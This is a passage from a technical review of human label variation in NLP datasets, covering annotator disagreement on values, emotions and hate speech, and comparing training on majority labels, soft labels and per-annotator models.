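### Three agreement rates from the same votes

Chetvergov and colleagues asked a narrower question: which one of the ten values does a short Russian text mainly express? Two language models first labelled a large pool of texts. The models chose the same value for about a third of the texts that both had labelled. From these, the team took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value and treated the models' choice as the reference label. Twelve people then labelled the 1,000 texts, with two people per text. The percentages that the team reports imply this breakdown:

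| What the two annotators chose | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both chose the reference label | 611 |
| One chose the reference label and the other did not | 339 |
| Both chose the same other value | 13 |
| Each chose a different other value | 37 |

At least one of the two annotators agreed with the reference label on 95.0 percent of the 1,000 texts, which suggests that the labels are nearly always right, but both agreed with it on only 61.1 percent. The annotators chose different labels from each other on 37.6 percent of the texts (kappa = 0.58), even though the team had used two models to select texts that seemed clear. Annotators would probably disagree more often on ordinary texts.

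The 95 percent figure adds almost nothing to the others, although it sounds much stronger. Individual annotators matched the reference label 78 percent of the time. If two such annotators answer independently, at least one will match it on about 95 percent of texts (1 − 0.22²), and both will on about 61 percent (0.78²). With a third such annotator, at least one would match it on about 99 percent and all three on about 47 percent, without any change in the texts or the labels.

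Some of this disagreement arises because annotators must choose one value, so someone who sees both tradition and conformity in a text has to drop one. When Chetvergov and colleagues gave the texts to 20 language models, 51 percent of the models' wrong answers were neighbours of the reference value on the circle, about twice the share expected by chance. That fits the idea that many of these labels name neighbouring values with no clear boundary between them.

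### Predicting which arguments will divide people

Annotators of ValueEval, a dataset of 9,324 arguments, could choose several values for each argument, but they still disagreed. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument that a multi-party political system would bring in new ideas. One annotator linked it to universalism, while another chose achievement and personal security. Both choices are defensible because more parties could give everyone a fairer chance, and they could also solve problems more effectively and so make citizens safer.

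Homayounirad and colleagues tested whether a model can predict which arguments will divide annotators. They used eight common values and the four annotators who had labelled the most arguments in common. An argument counted as contested for a value if at least one of the four gave a different answer. They either predicted each person's label and checked whether the predictions differed, or trained a model directly on whether the argument was contested. The results are F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1.

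| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best model that predicted each person's label | 0.36 |
| Random guessing | 0.51 |
| Best model that predicted disagreement directly | 0.80 |

The first approach is fragile because one wrong prediction out of four can create a false disagreement or hide a real one. The comparison also favoured the second approach, because the team could balance that approach's data by adding paraphrased arguments but couldn't do the same for the first. Still, a model that scores 0.80 could help a team decide which arguments need more votes, without knowing how any particular person would answer.

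It is less clear which values divide people most. In ValueEval, achievement was among the more contested values and dependability among the less contested. Homayounirad and colleagues think this is because achievement is more closely tied to personal goals. But in Epstein and colleagues' data, annotators differed more over dependability (1.5 points) than over achievement (1.0). Both measures partly reflect how often a value comes up, so neither ranking is likely to hold for other kinds of text.

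### When different values favour different answers

People can also agree on which values are relevant and disagree about what to do. ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations, lists the values, rights and duties that bear on each situation and labels whether each supports or opposes the action. For example, a duty of care supports waking up your boyfriend if he sleeps too long, and respect for his autonomy opposes it. A single label for the situation would have to leave out one of these considerations.

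In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) trained a model on each situation together with the value behind each label. An extra term in the loss pushes the model's average prediction for each value towards the observed share of labels. They compared this model with one trained only on each situation's majority label.

Calibration here is the slope of the observed share of "support" labels against the model's predicted probability, and the ideal slope is 1. With Schwartz's ten values, the average slope was 0.42 for the majority-label model and 0.98 for the new model. A 10-point rise in the majority-label model's predicted probability therefore went with only about a 4-point rise in the observed share.

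Most of the improvement in accuracy came from knowing the value. On the duties part of ValuePrism, Parappan and Henao measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen "support" case above an "oppose" case. The score was 0.62 when they grouped labels at random, 0.77 when they grouped them by the meaning of the stated duty, and 0.78 when they also used the extra loss term.

They also report that sorting the duty labels by Schwartz value removes 98 percent of the disagreement. They measure disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all labels are the same and 1 bit when they split evenly between two classes. Much of this reduction comes simply from dividing a few labels among many groups. If a situation has two "support" and two "oppose" labels and each lands in a separate group, no group contains any disagreement, whatever the groups mean. ValuePrism has only about seven labels per situation,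 so sorting by the ten Schwartz values will often separate them. The same effect probably helps explain why, for the chatbot conversations in DICES, grouping annotators by gender removed 2 percent of the disagreement and grouping them by five traits removed 51 percent.

Another reason for caution about the results with Schwartz's values is that Parappan and Henao assigned the values with a language model whose input included each label ("support" or "oppose"). The assigned value may therefore partly reveal the label. Psychologists judged 95 percent of a sample of 3,000 assignments correct, but that doesn't rule this out.

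ValuePrism can't show differences between people or cultures. GPT-4 generated its labels and people checked their quality, so there are no individual annotators to compare. The dataset only shows that different values can support different answers to the same question.

### Personal values and community norms

Suppose two people answer a survey question about whether it is acceptable to skip a family gathering for work. One says yes because they would do it themselves. The other would also do it, but says no because their relatives would disapprove. They have the same opinion but interpreted the question differently.

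Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, separated these two questions in a dataset called Re3Culture. They recruited more than 700 people, with over 150 from each of China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose realistic questions about topics such as family and work, ranked the values that should guide the answer, and wrote a response. They did this from two perspectives, their own and the one they believed most people in their community would recognise. (These are values that guide a judgement, whereas Epstein and colleagues' annotators looked for values in someone else's text.)

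The same people's profiles of what they personally valued and what they thought their community expected were similar but not identical. If a dataset's question doesn't specify which perspective to answer from, the labels will mix the two, and some of the disagreement will come from the wording of the question. Asking a language model to play members of a community doesn't solve this, because in nearly all the cultures the simulated answers were closer to the community profile than to the personal one.

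Of these value studies, Re3Culture also provides the best evidence of cultural difference. Yao and colleagues compared each country's full sample with random subsets of that sample and with the samples from other countries. Each country's value profile was closer to those of its own subsets, even small ones, than to those of other countries, so chance and sample size don't explain the gap between countries.

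But the differences within countries were nearly as large. On Schwartz's values, the average gap between demographic groups in the same country was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between countries. The within-country figure is probably somewhat inflated, because smaller groups have noisier averages. Even so, a team that recruited only young people from each country could mistake their views for the national culture.

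The other value studies show only differences between individuals or, for Epstein and colleagues, between political groups. Epstein and colleagues' annotators were all in the US, ValueEval's all had Western backgrounds, and Chetvergov and colleagues did not compare annotators from different cultures.

Individual examples from Re3Culture don't show cultural differences either. One participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The first cared most about accuracy, and the second about social harm and public order. Yao and colleagues use the pair to show that the same answer can reflect different values. The pair does show this, but two people from Singapore could have differed in the same way.

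People's priorities also change with the situation. Yao and colleagues used participants' answers to a general values questionnaire to predict which of two values they would each rank higher on a specific question. The predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions about law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times as much weight as conformity on questions about personal life choices. Knowing an annotator's general values is therefore unlikely to help much in predicting a particular label.

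### Twenty-seven emotions

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on emotion. In this study, 82 annotators labelled 58,009 Reddit comments, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Three annotators labelled each comment and could choose several emotions. Two more labelled it if no two of the first three had chosen the same emotion. Annotators judged what the writer was feeling without knowing who the writer was or which forum the comment came from.

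Google Research built the *GoEmotions* list of emotions partly around agreement. According to its announcement, it considered 56 emotions and dropped those that annotators rarely chose, confused with similar emotions or found hard to detect in text. The dropped emotions included boredom and calmness. Agreement on the original list would probably have been lower.

At least two annotators shared an emotion on 94 percent of comments, but at least three did on only 31 percent. The 27 kappas average 0.29 and vary widely:

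| Emotion | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 |
| Love | 0.56 |
| Amusement | 0.47 |
| Anger | 0.31 |
| Annoyance | 0.19 |
| Nervousness | 0.14 |
| Grief | 0.10 |

Agreement tends to be high when an emotion has its own vocabulary, such as "thanks" for gratitude or "lol" for amusement. Annoyance is common but has no such vocabulary, and the guidelines define it as mild anger, so annotators have to decide where annoyance ends and anger begins. When Demszky and colleagues merged the 27 emotions into six broad ones, which put anger and annoyance together, their classifier's average F1 rose from 0.46 to 0.64. The classifier no longer had to make the distinctions that people found hardest.

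The finer labels can still be useful when agreement is low. Demszky and colleagues found 27 separate patterns in the ratings that annotators shared more than chance would explain, so something in the comments led people to the same distinctions, though not very reliably.

Before training their model, the team deleted every emotion label that only one annotator had chosen for a comment. Like majority voting, this removes many mistakes but also many minority readings. The team released all the original votes, so other researchers can undo the deletion.

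All 82 annotators were native English speakers from India, so the disagreements in the dataset can't show whether people from other cultures would read the comments differently. Demszky and colleagues cite a study in which Indian and American English speakers distinguished emotions along largely the same dimensions, but that study was about tone of voice, and Reddit comments depend more on slang, in-jokes and local references.

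### How predictable emotion labels can be

If people disagree about a comment, no model can match all of them. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tries to estimate how much of a model's error this explains. The model has to predict the label of a randomly chosen annotator. Its best strategy is to give the most common answer, so the lowest possible error on a comment is

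e* = 1 − (the share of people who would choose the most common label)

Suppose 60 percent of people would label a comment "annoyance", 30 percent "anger" and 10 percent "disappointment". A model that always answers "annoyance" will be wrong 40 percent of the time, and no other strategy does better. The entropy of these shares is

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

Fano's inequality converts entropy into a minimum error rate, though usually a looser one than e*. Researchers don't know the true shares, so they have to estimate them from the votes, and GoEmotions has about three per comment. The table shows what three votes on the example comment would look like.

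| Votes | Probability | Estimated entropy | Estimated minimum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 24.4% | 0 | 0% |
| Two the same | 64.8% | 0.92 | 33.3% |
| All different | 10.8% | 1.58 | 66.7% |
| Average | | 0.77 | 28.8% |
| True value | | 1.30 | 40.0% |

On average, three votes make people look more united than they are. They often miss the rarer answers, and whichever label happens to be ahead looks more dominant than it is. The usual approximation for the resulting bias in entropy is

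bias ≈ −(K − 1) / (2n ln 2)

where K is the number of labels that people actually use for the comment and n is the number of votes. For the example it gives −0.48 bits, close to the exact figure of −0.53. With 100 votes it would be about −0.01. Collecting three votes on thousands of comments doesn't help, because the estimates are too low on average and the errors don't cancel out.

Underestimating the minimum possible error makes a model seem to have more room for improvement than it does, and overcorrecting the estimate has the opposite effect. Inoshita shows the size of this effect for a public classifier that sorts GoEmotions comments into six broad emotions and neutral. The classifier is wrong 38.8 percent of the time. Without correction, the estimated minimum error is 25.8 percent, which suggests the classifier could improve by 13 points. A standard correction for small samples raises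 the estimate to 39.1 percent, slightly above the classifier's actual error, which suggests no room for improvement.

Some disagreement also comes from slips, which better annotation could remove. Inoshita therefore estimates how often each annotator answers at random and adjusts for it. To avoid circular results, he uses some of each comment's annotators to estimate the unavoidable error and the others to score the classifier. His estimates of the unavoidable share of the classifier's error range from 38 to 103 percent, depending on the method. A share above 100 percent is impossible, so some of the corrections must overshoot. He claims only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable, which holds under his most cautious assumptions.

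That share applies to one classifier, not to emotion recognition in general. GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, made more errors on the same comments, and the cautious estimate of its unavoidable share was only 28.5 percent. The adjustment for slips can detect an annotator who clicks at random but not one who consistently misunderstands a slang term. Inoshita acknowledges that, with so few votes, it also can't fully separate slips from small-sample bias.

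Among individual emotions, the minimum error is 21.8 percent for "neutral" and only 0.3 percent for grief. The grief figure is low because annotators hardly ever choose that label. A model that never predicts grief would be wrong only about 0.3 percent of the time, but it would miss every case of grief. Inoshita attributes such low figures to rare emotions with high agreement, although grief has the lowest kappa in the dataset.

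These limits all assume the model sees only the text. A model that also knows who is answering could do better, as Epstein and colleagues tried to show with their 25 questions. How much better depends on why people disagree. If the people who see anger in the example comment would always see it, a model that knew them well enough could in principle predict every label, but knowing them won't help if they are torn and might answer differently next week.

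## What models learn from one label, label shares or individual annotators

Three annotators voted on the comment about the changed street, one for "hateful" and two for "not hateful". A team can turn these votes into a training target in three ways. With a hard label, the target is "not hateful". With a soft label, it is one third "hateful" and two thirds "not hateful". A per-annotator model predicts each annotator's vote separately, so its targets are the three votes.

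Let q be the probability that a model gives to "hateful", and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be a per-annotator model's predictions for the three people. The cross-entropy losses are:

- Hard label: −log(1 − q)
- Soft label: −⅓ log q − ⅔ log(1 − q)
- Per-annotator: −log q₁ − log(1 − q₂) − log(1 − q₃)

The gap between a prediction and its target determines how hard a training step pushes on the model's score. Suppose every prediction currently stands at 0.40:

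| Target | Push | Where the push stops |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −0.40 | 0 |
| Soft label | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| Annotator 1, who voted "hateful" | +0.60 | 1 |
| Annotators 2 and 3 | −0.40 each | 0 |

The three pushes on the per-annotator model add up to −0.20, three times the soft-label push. The layers shared by all three predictions therefore learn roughly what they would learn from a soft label. Only the parts specific to one annotator can learn who disagreed.

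The targets also require different annotation records. Training on hard labels requires only each comment's winning label, training on soft labels requires the vote counts, and training a per-annotator model requires a record of who cast each vote. If each comment has only one annotator, soft labels aren't useful because the one label given always has a 100 percent share. The team can still train a per-annotator model, as long as it recorded who labelled each comment and each person labelled many comments.

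### Memorising a single vote

In theory, a model trained on one random vote per item learns the same proportions as it would from a soft label, unless it memorises the votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (*Same Target, Different Basins*, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10H, the set of small pictures with about 50 votes each. They trained a network from scratch for 200 passes through the training pictures. In some runs they drew a new random vote for each picture before every pass, and in others they kept the same vote for several passes. The table gives the average cross-entropy between the network's predictions and people's vote shares on new pictures, where lower is better.

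| Training label | Loss |
|---|---|
| Soft label | 0.510 |
| New random vote every pass | 0.505 |
| New random vote every 5 passes | 0.546 |
| New random vote every 10 passes | 0.605 |
| New random vote every 50 passes | 0.669 |
| Majority label | 0.728 |

Fresh votes worked as well as soft labels, as the algebra predicts. The longer a vote stayed the same, the worse the predictions became. The experiment didn't include a vote that never changes, as in single annotation, but the trend suggests it would do worse than 0.669. The problem is probably milder for text classifiers, because teams usually start from a pretrained language model and make only a few passes through the labels.

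As a control, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each picture the vote shares of another picture. Accuracy fell to 12 percent, close to guessing among ten classes. The benefit of vote shares therefore depends on matching them to the right item, and doesn't come merely from spreading each label over several classes.

With only five votes per picture, training on one vote at a time gave a lower loss (0.560) than training on soft labels (0.586). A soft label made from five votes is a rough estimate, and a network that fits it exactly also fits its errors. Training on one vote at a time did better in all 12 comparisons of this kind, but each used only five runs, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

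### Soft labels on text

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) compared majority labels with soft labels on two text datasets and one image dataset. They trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained model, so that only the labels and separately tuned settings, such as the learning rate, differed. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between people's vote shares and the model's probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect match.

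| Dataset | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, soft | Distance, hard | Distance, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN (politeness) | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H (more contested pictures) | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels brought the predictions closer to the human votes on all three datasets and improved accuracy on one. Singh and colleagues report that the distance fell by an average of 32 percent, but that is the figure for the picture dataset alone. It fell by 13 and 16 percent on the two text datasets, so the average across all three is 20 percent.

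They also checked whether the models were less certain about items that divided people more. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28, but even the better model's uncertainty was a poor predictor of which sentence pairs people would dispute.

The broadest comparison on text is *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025), which tested 14 training methods on six datasets. It used pretrained models of about 100 million parameters and, for the English data, Llama 3 8B. Two of the simplest methods, soft labels and repeated labelling, did best. Repeated labelling turns every vote into a separate training example. Each of the two clearly beat majority labels in 68 of 78 comparisons, where a comparison is one dataset, one model and one way of scoring.

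Most of the scores measured how well predictions matched vote shares, which favours methods that train on those shares. Kurniawan and colleagues list the ten exceptions for each method, so it is possible to separate the results. The table shows how often soft labels clearly beat majority labels:

| Task | Scored against the majority label | Scored against vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, offensiveness, misogyny | 4 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
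| NLI, moral sentiment, legal problems | 14 of 16 | 32 of 32 |

On hate speech and similar tasks, soft labels don't reliably help a model predict the majority's answer. The case for them is strong when a team wants to know how people's opinions divide. Four of the six failures in the top left cell involved Llama, so larger models may gain less from soft labels when scored against the majority label.

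Repeated labelling and soft labels have the same average loss, yet repeated labelling worked better with Llama on ChaosNLI and on one hate speech dataset. Training the soft-label models for longer didn't close the gap. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from being free to fit one vote at a time, which resembles what Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found with pictures. However, repeated labelling makes ChaosNLI a hundred times larger, so training takes more computation. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also tried showing each picture once per pass and working through its votes in turn, which avoids the extra computation, but they tested this only on pictures.

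A model can also learn from both kinds of label. In *Beyond Black & White* (2021), Fornaciari and colleagues proposed a model with one output that learns the gold label and another that learns the vote shares. Xu and Jurgens describe learning the vote shares as a way to reduce overconfidence on ambiguous texts. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that this method improved results even on part-of-speech tagging, where annotators have much less room for opinion. In Kurniawan and colleagues' comparison, a similar method ranked only seventh among the 13 alternatives to majority labels, well behind soft labels alone.

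Kurniawan and colleagues also asked 18 practising lawyers to compare pairs of predictions about which areas of law applied to requests for legal help, and to choose the one they preferred. With Llama, soft labels (vote shares) ranked first of 13 methods, majority labels fourth and repeated labelling eighth. With the smaller model, soft labels ranked fifth and majority labels eighth. Each pair of methods received only about eight judgements per model, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but the advantage of soft labels over majority labels was smaller in the lawyers' judgements than in the automatic scores.

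### A separate output for each annotator

Majority labels can contradict each other even if every annotator is consistent. In an example from Davani and colleagues, two posts contain the same phrase, but they get opposite labels because most of the people who see the first post find the phrase offensive and most of those who see the second do not. A model trained on these labels has to treat the difference as noise, but a per-annotator model could learn that some annotators object to the phrase and others don't.

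Davani and colleagues tested three per-annotator designs on the Gab Hate Corpus, a set of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators labelled the corpus, with about three labelling each post. All three designs used BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. The simplest trains a complete network for each annotator. The other two use one shared network to process the text for all annotators. One of these adds a single final layer with 18 outputs, one per annotator, and the other adds a separate final layer, called a head, for each annotator.

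When a post has three votes, only the outputs for those three annotators are trained on it. To classify a new post, the model predicts all 18 votes and takes the majority. The table gives the F1 score for hateful posts, measured against the majority label.

| Model | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 min |
| Complete network per annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 min |
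| Shared network, one layer with 18 outputs | 56.9 | 22.8 min |
| Shared network, separate heads | 59.5 | 22.3 min |

Training a complete network for each annotator worked worst, probably because each network learned only from the posts its annotator had labelled. Using one model with a separate head for each annotator worked best and took hardly any longer to train than the ordinary model.

Part of that advantage may come from flagging fewer posts. The separate-heads model and the majority-label model classified 1,945 posts differently. Based on Davani and colleagues' breakdown, the separate-heads model produced about 890 fewer false alarms but also caught about 290 fewer hateful posts. A team could make a similar trade-off by requiring a higher probability before the majority-label model flags a post. The study doesn't compare the two models at matched thresholds.

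The heads predicted individual votes with an F1 of 63.2. Davani and colleagues don't report a score for a model that predicts the same vote for every annotator on an item, so this F1 doesn't show how much the heads learned about each person.

The results on emotions were weaker. GoEmotions has 82 annotators, and 29 of them contributed fewer than 1,000 training labels. Emotions such as fear are also rare, so some annotators' heads had no positive examples. Separate heads beat majority labels on two of six emotions with all 82 annotators, and on four of six with only the 53 busiest. The differences were mostly within the normal variation between runs. Dropping the other 29 annotators also discards their opinions, which separate heads are partly meant to preserve.

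Separate heads do provide a natural measure of how contested a post is. If k of n predicted votes are "hateful", the variance of the votes is

k(n − k) / n²

The variance of the heads' predictions is 0 when they all agree and 0.25 when they split evenly. It correlated better with annotators' actual disagreement than the majority-label model's own confidence did. On the Gab posts, it averaged 0.049 when the model matched the majority label and 0.170 when it didn't, so it could help a moderator choose which posts to review. But Davani and colleagues also trained a model without heads to predict disagreement directly, and it did about as well (a correlation of 0.47). So a team that only wants to find contested posts doesn't need to model each annotator. This agrees with Homayounirad and colleagues' results on values.

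### When there are too many annotators for separate heads

Eighteen heads are manageable, but some crowdsourced datasets have thousands of annotators, many of whom labelled only a few texts. One solution is annotator embeddings, where the model stores a short list of numbers for each annotator and combines it with its representation of the text to predict that person's label.

In the simplest case, the list contains one number, which measures how readily the person calls something hateful. Suppose a comment has a score of −0.7, or a 33 percent chance of being labeled "hateful". Adding an annotator's number of +1.5 raises the score to 0.8 and the chance to 69 percent, while adding −0.5 instead lowers the chance to 23 percent. With more numbers, the model can represent someone who is strict about religion and relaxed about swearing. Some versions add further information, and Xu and Jurgens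 cite *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) as one that also builds embeddings from the annotations.

Embeddings need less data per person than heads, because all annotators share the parameters that turn an embedding into a prediction. They still need some labels from each person, and a new annotator has no embedding. This limitation shows in Orlikowski and colleagues' results, where identifying annotators helped a great deal for people in the training data, but the model had little information about new annotators.

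In Gordon and colleagues' jury learning (2022), a developer decides the makeup of a jury, and the system fills the seats with matching annotators from the dataset. A model then predicts each annotator's vote from embeddings of the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographic group. A developer could give Black annotators half the seats for posts about race, even if only 13 percent of the annotators in the dataset are Black.

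Jury learning needs much more information about annotators than a model with a separate head for each one. *Beyond Majority Voting* lists gender, race, education, politics, age, parenthood and religiosity, which most datasets don't record. The jurors' votes are also predictions, so if a dataset has only three annotators from some group, the votes in that group's seats will always be predictions of how the same three people would vote, however many seats the developer assigns to the group.

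*Beyond Majority Voting* tries to group annotators without any personal information. Its method has four steps:

1. For each pair of annotators, measure agreement on the texts that both labelled, usually with Cohen's kappa.
2. Sort the annotators into clusters, so that people who agree with each other end up together. The number of clusters is normally the smallest number of votes on any text, which is usually three.
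3. Give each text a majority label from each cluster.
4. Train a model with one output per cluster, and take the majority of its predictions.

Davani and colleagues suggested clustering annotators when the pool is large. This gives each output more data, but it still applies majority voting within each cluster, so an annotator who disagrees with the rest of their cluster is outvoted. Annotators who never labelled the same texts are also hard to assign to clusters.

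The study covers 40 datasets in 18 languages but clusters annotators in only 15 of them. In the other 25, the same few people labelled every text, so each person already counted as a cluster. On the 15 clustered datasets, models with a separate head for each cluster beat models with a separate head for each annotator 11 times, and beat models trained on majority labels every time. These scores measure agreement with the majority label, so they don't show whether the clusters preserved minority views.

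The comparison with majority labels has a more serious problem. On several datasets, the majority-label model scored almost exactly what a model would get by giving every text the most common label:

| Dataset | Always the most common label | Majority-label model | Clusters with separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambican Portuguese sentiment | 26.5 | 26.5 | 62.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin sentiment | 23.7 | 23.5 | 62.5 |
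| English hate speech | 47.5 | 47.4 | 73.6 |

The scores are macro F1. These three datasets show the largest gains from clustering, and on each the majority-label model had apparently learned nothing. The English posts come from the Gab Hate Corpus. Davani and colleagues' precision and recall on that corpus imply a macro F1 of about 76 for their ordinary majority-label model, which is higher than the clustered model's score. A fourth baseline, for Yoruba sentiment, appears as 51.9 in one place and 21.9 in another. A more believable estimate of the benefit comes from the remaining 11 datasets, where clustering improved on majority labels by 0.3 to 12.2 points, with a median of 3.3.

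### Learning the annotator instead of the task

A model can also pick up annotators' habits when nobody wants it to. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied this in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, using three datasets whose annotators wrote the texts as well as the answers. One was the NLI dataset MNLI. The other two, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, contain multiple-choice questions, most of which were written by a few people.

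Geva and colleagues added the writer's identity to BERT's input for each example. This raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.2 points, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. They also tested whether the model could identify the writer from the text. On OpenBookQA, it identified the person who had written 24 percent of the examples with an F1 of 0.8. It did much worse on MNLI, which has 380 writers, none of them dominant.

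Finally, they tested models on examples written by people whose work wasn't in the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy for all five groups of writers they tried was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On the other two datasets, it dropped in about half the cases.

To check whether the new writers' questions were simply harder, Geva and colleagues moved some of each of the most prolific writers' examples from the test set into training, one writer at a time, keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on that person's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model mainly needed examples of how that person wrote, and the questions were not too hard for it. On MNLI the change was marginal.

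Hate speech annotators label posts they didn't write, so a model can't recognise them by their writing style. It can still learn their labelling habits if they labelled different kinds of posts, as in the earlier example of a strict annotator who received all the comments about religion. Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on annotators who contributed nothing to the training data, which would expose some of these problems. But this conflicts with per-annotator training, because those models have no head or embedding for a new person.

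### Confidence on contested hate speech

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, compared all three training targets on HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The team trained three versions of BERT:

- The hard-label model learned from the majority label.
- The soft-label model learned from the vote shares.
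- The per-annotator model had a head for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts. To classify a new post, it averaged the heads' probabilities.

About half the test posts, 950 in all, were contested. On 405 of these, the annotators were divided between "hate speech" and "offensive", and nobody chose "normal". Muhumuza and colleagues call these 405 posts boundary cases. All the accuracies in the table are measured against the majority label.

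| | Hard label | Soft label | Per-annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all posts | 0.691 | 0.691 | 0.688 |
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy, contested posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy, boundary cases | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Mean confidence when wrong on boundary cases | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the damage from majority voting, and that only better annotation can. They point to the gap of 22 to 28 points between unanimous and contested posts. But even an ideal model would show a large gap, because the majority label on a contested post depends on just three votes.

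The observed gap doesn't show that majority labels harmed the model, because even an ideal model can score lower on contested posts. Suppose three annotators label each post, and the posts are all of a kind that 60 percent of people would call hate speech and 40 percent would call offensive. An ideal model always answers "hate speech". This matches the majority label on 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.288) = 60 percent of posts that split two to one and 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064) = 77 percent of unanimous posts, a gap of 17 points. If opinion divides 70 to 30, the model scores 70 percent on contested posts and 93 percent on unanimous ones, a gap of 23 points.

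For the same reason, soft labels were unlikely to improve accuracy on these posts. A model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split in favor of "hate speech" and one that gives "hate speech" a probability of 100% produce the same label, so they receive the same accuracy score.

The per-annotator model correctly labelled only 24.5 percent of contested posts whose majority label was "offensive", compared with 45.4 percent for the hard-label model. Muhumuza and colleagues call this a collapse, but their other figures imply that the per-annotator model was right on about 72 percent of contested posts whose majority label was "normal", compared with 57 percent for the hard-label model. It seems to have avoided the middle category, "offensive", rather than lost the ability to judge contested posts.

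Averaging the heads may contribute to this, and it also aggregates the votes again. If most heads predict "hate speech" and a minority predict "offensive", the minority lowers the average but rarely changes the answer. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They credit the averaging rule to Davani and colleagues, who actually took a majority vote of the heads, which would also outvote the minority. Testing whether the heads learned what their annotators think would require comparing each head's predictions with that annotator's votes on new posts.

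In the study, the hard-label model was more confident than the soft-label model when it was wrong on boundary cases. It gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.710, compared with 0.648 for the soft-label model. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, because majority labels overstate how many annotators hold the more common opinion. A moderation system that sends only uncertain cases to a person would miss more of these errors if it used the hard-label model.

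The per-annotator model's 0.495 is harder to interpret. Its heads may have correctly predicted that people would disagree, or heads with as few as 50 training posts may have had low confidence on everything. Low confidence on errors also doesn't establish good calibration, because a model could have equally low confidence when it is right. The study doesn't compare confidence with accuracy across all boundary cases, so it can't show which model was best calibrated.

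### Same words, different labels

HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice. Muhumuza and colleagues used these highlights to test whether boundary disagreements were errors. They measured the overlap between each pair of annotators by dividing the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted. If one person highlights four words and another highlights three of them, the overlap is 0.75.

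Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels, 58 percent had an overlap of at least 0.5 in the words they highlighted, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed on the label and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Annotators who disagreed had generally noticed the same parts of the post, so it is unlikely that most had read it carelessly.

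The overlap doesn't show why the annotators chose different labels. One person may have a lower threshold for hate, or may have misunderstood how the guidelines separate hate from offence. Two people can also highlight the same slur while one takes it as an attack and the other as a joke. Even a hurried annotator would probably highlight the one obvious slur in a short post.

The claim that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between hate and offence is also weaker than it sounds. Boundary cases make up 42.6 percent of contested posts, but two-to-one splits can involve only three pairs of labels, so an even spread would give each pair about a third. The significance test that Muhumuza and colleagues report supports a different claim, that posts with the majority label "offensive" are contested more often (68 percent) than those labelled "hate speech" (51 percent) or "normal" (36 percent).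 This would be expected of a middle category, which people can confuse with the category on either side.

### Robustness beyond the training data

The claim that vote shares make models more robust comes from research on images. Peterson and colleagues released CIFAR-10H in 2019 and reported in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that networks trained on people's vote shares did better on pictures from other datasets and were harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to the pixels.

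New annotation can help a model by correcting wrong labels or by showing how annotators' votes split. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates these two effects. On a dataset of ambiguous images, vote shares added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy beyond the gain from correcting the majority label. The added gain was smaller on ordinary handwritten digits, which people rarely dispute.

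The text studies use "robust" differently. Singh and colleagues mean that soft-label models can train for longer before they overfit, while Davani and colleagues mean that results vary less between runs. On the Gab posts, F1 typically varied by 0.2 points for the separate-heads model and by 1.2 points for the majority-label model. Both properties are useful, but neither shows how well a model would classify posts from another platform or slurs misspelled to avoid detection.

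In separate studies, Kurniawan, Singh, Davani and Muhumuza and their colleagues tested each model on texts from the same dataset it had trained on, so none of these studies provides evidence that soft labels or per-annotator training protect text models against unfamiliar or manipulated inputs.

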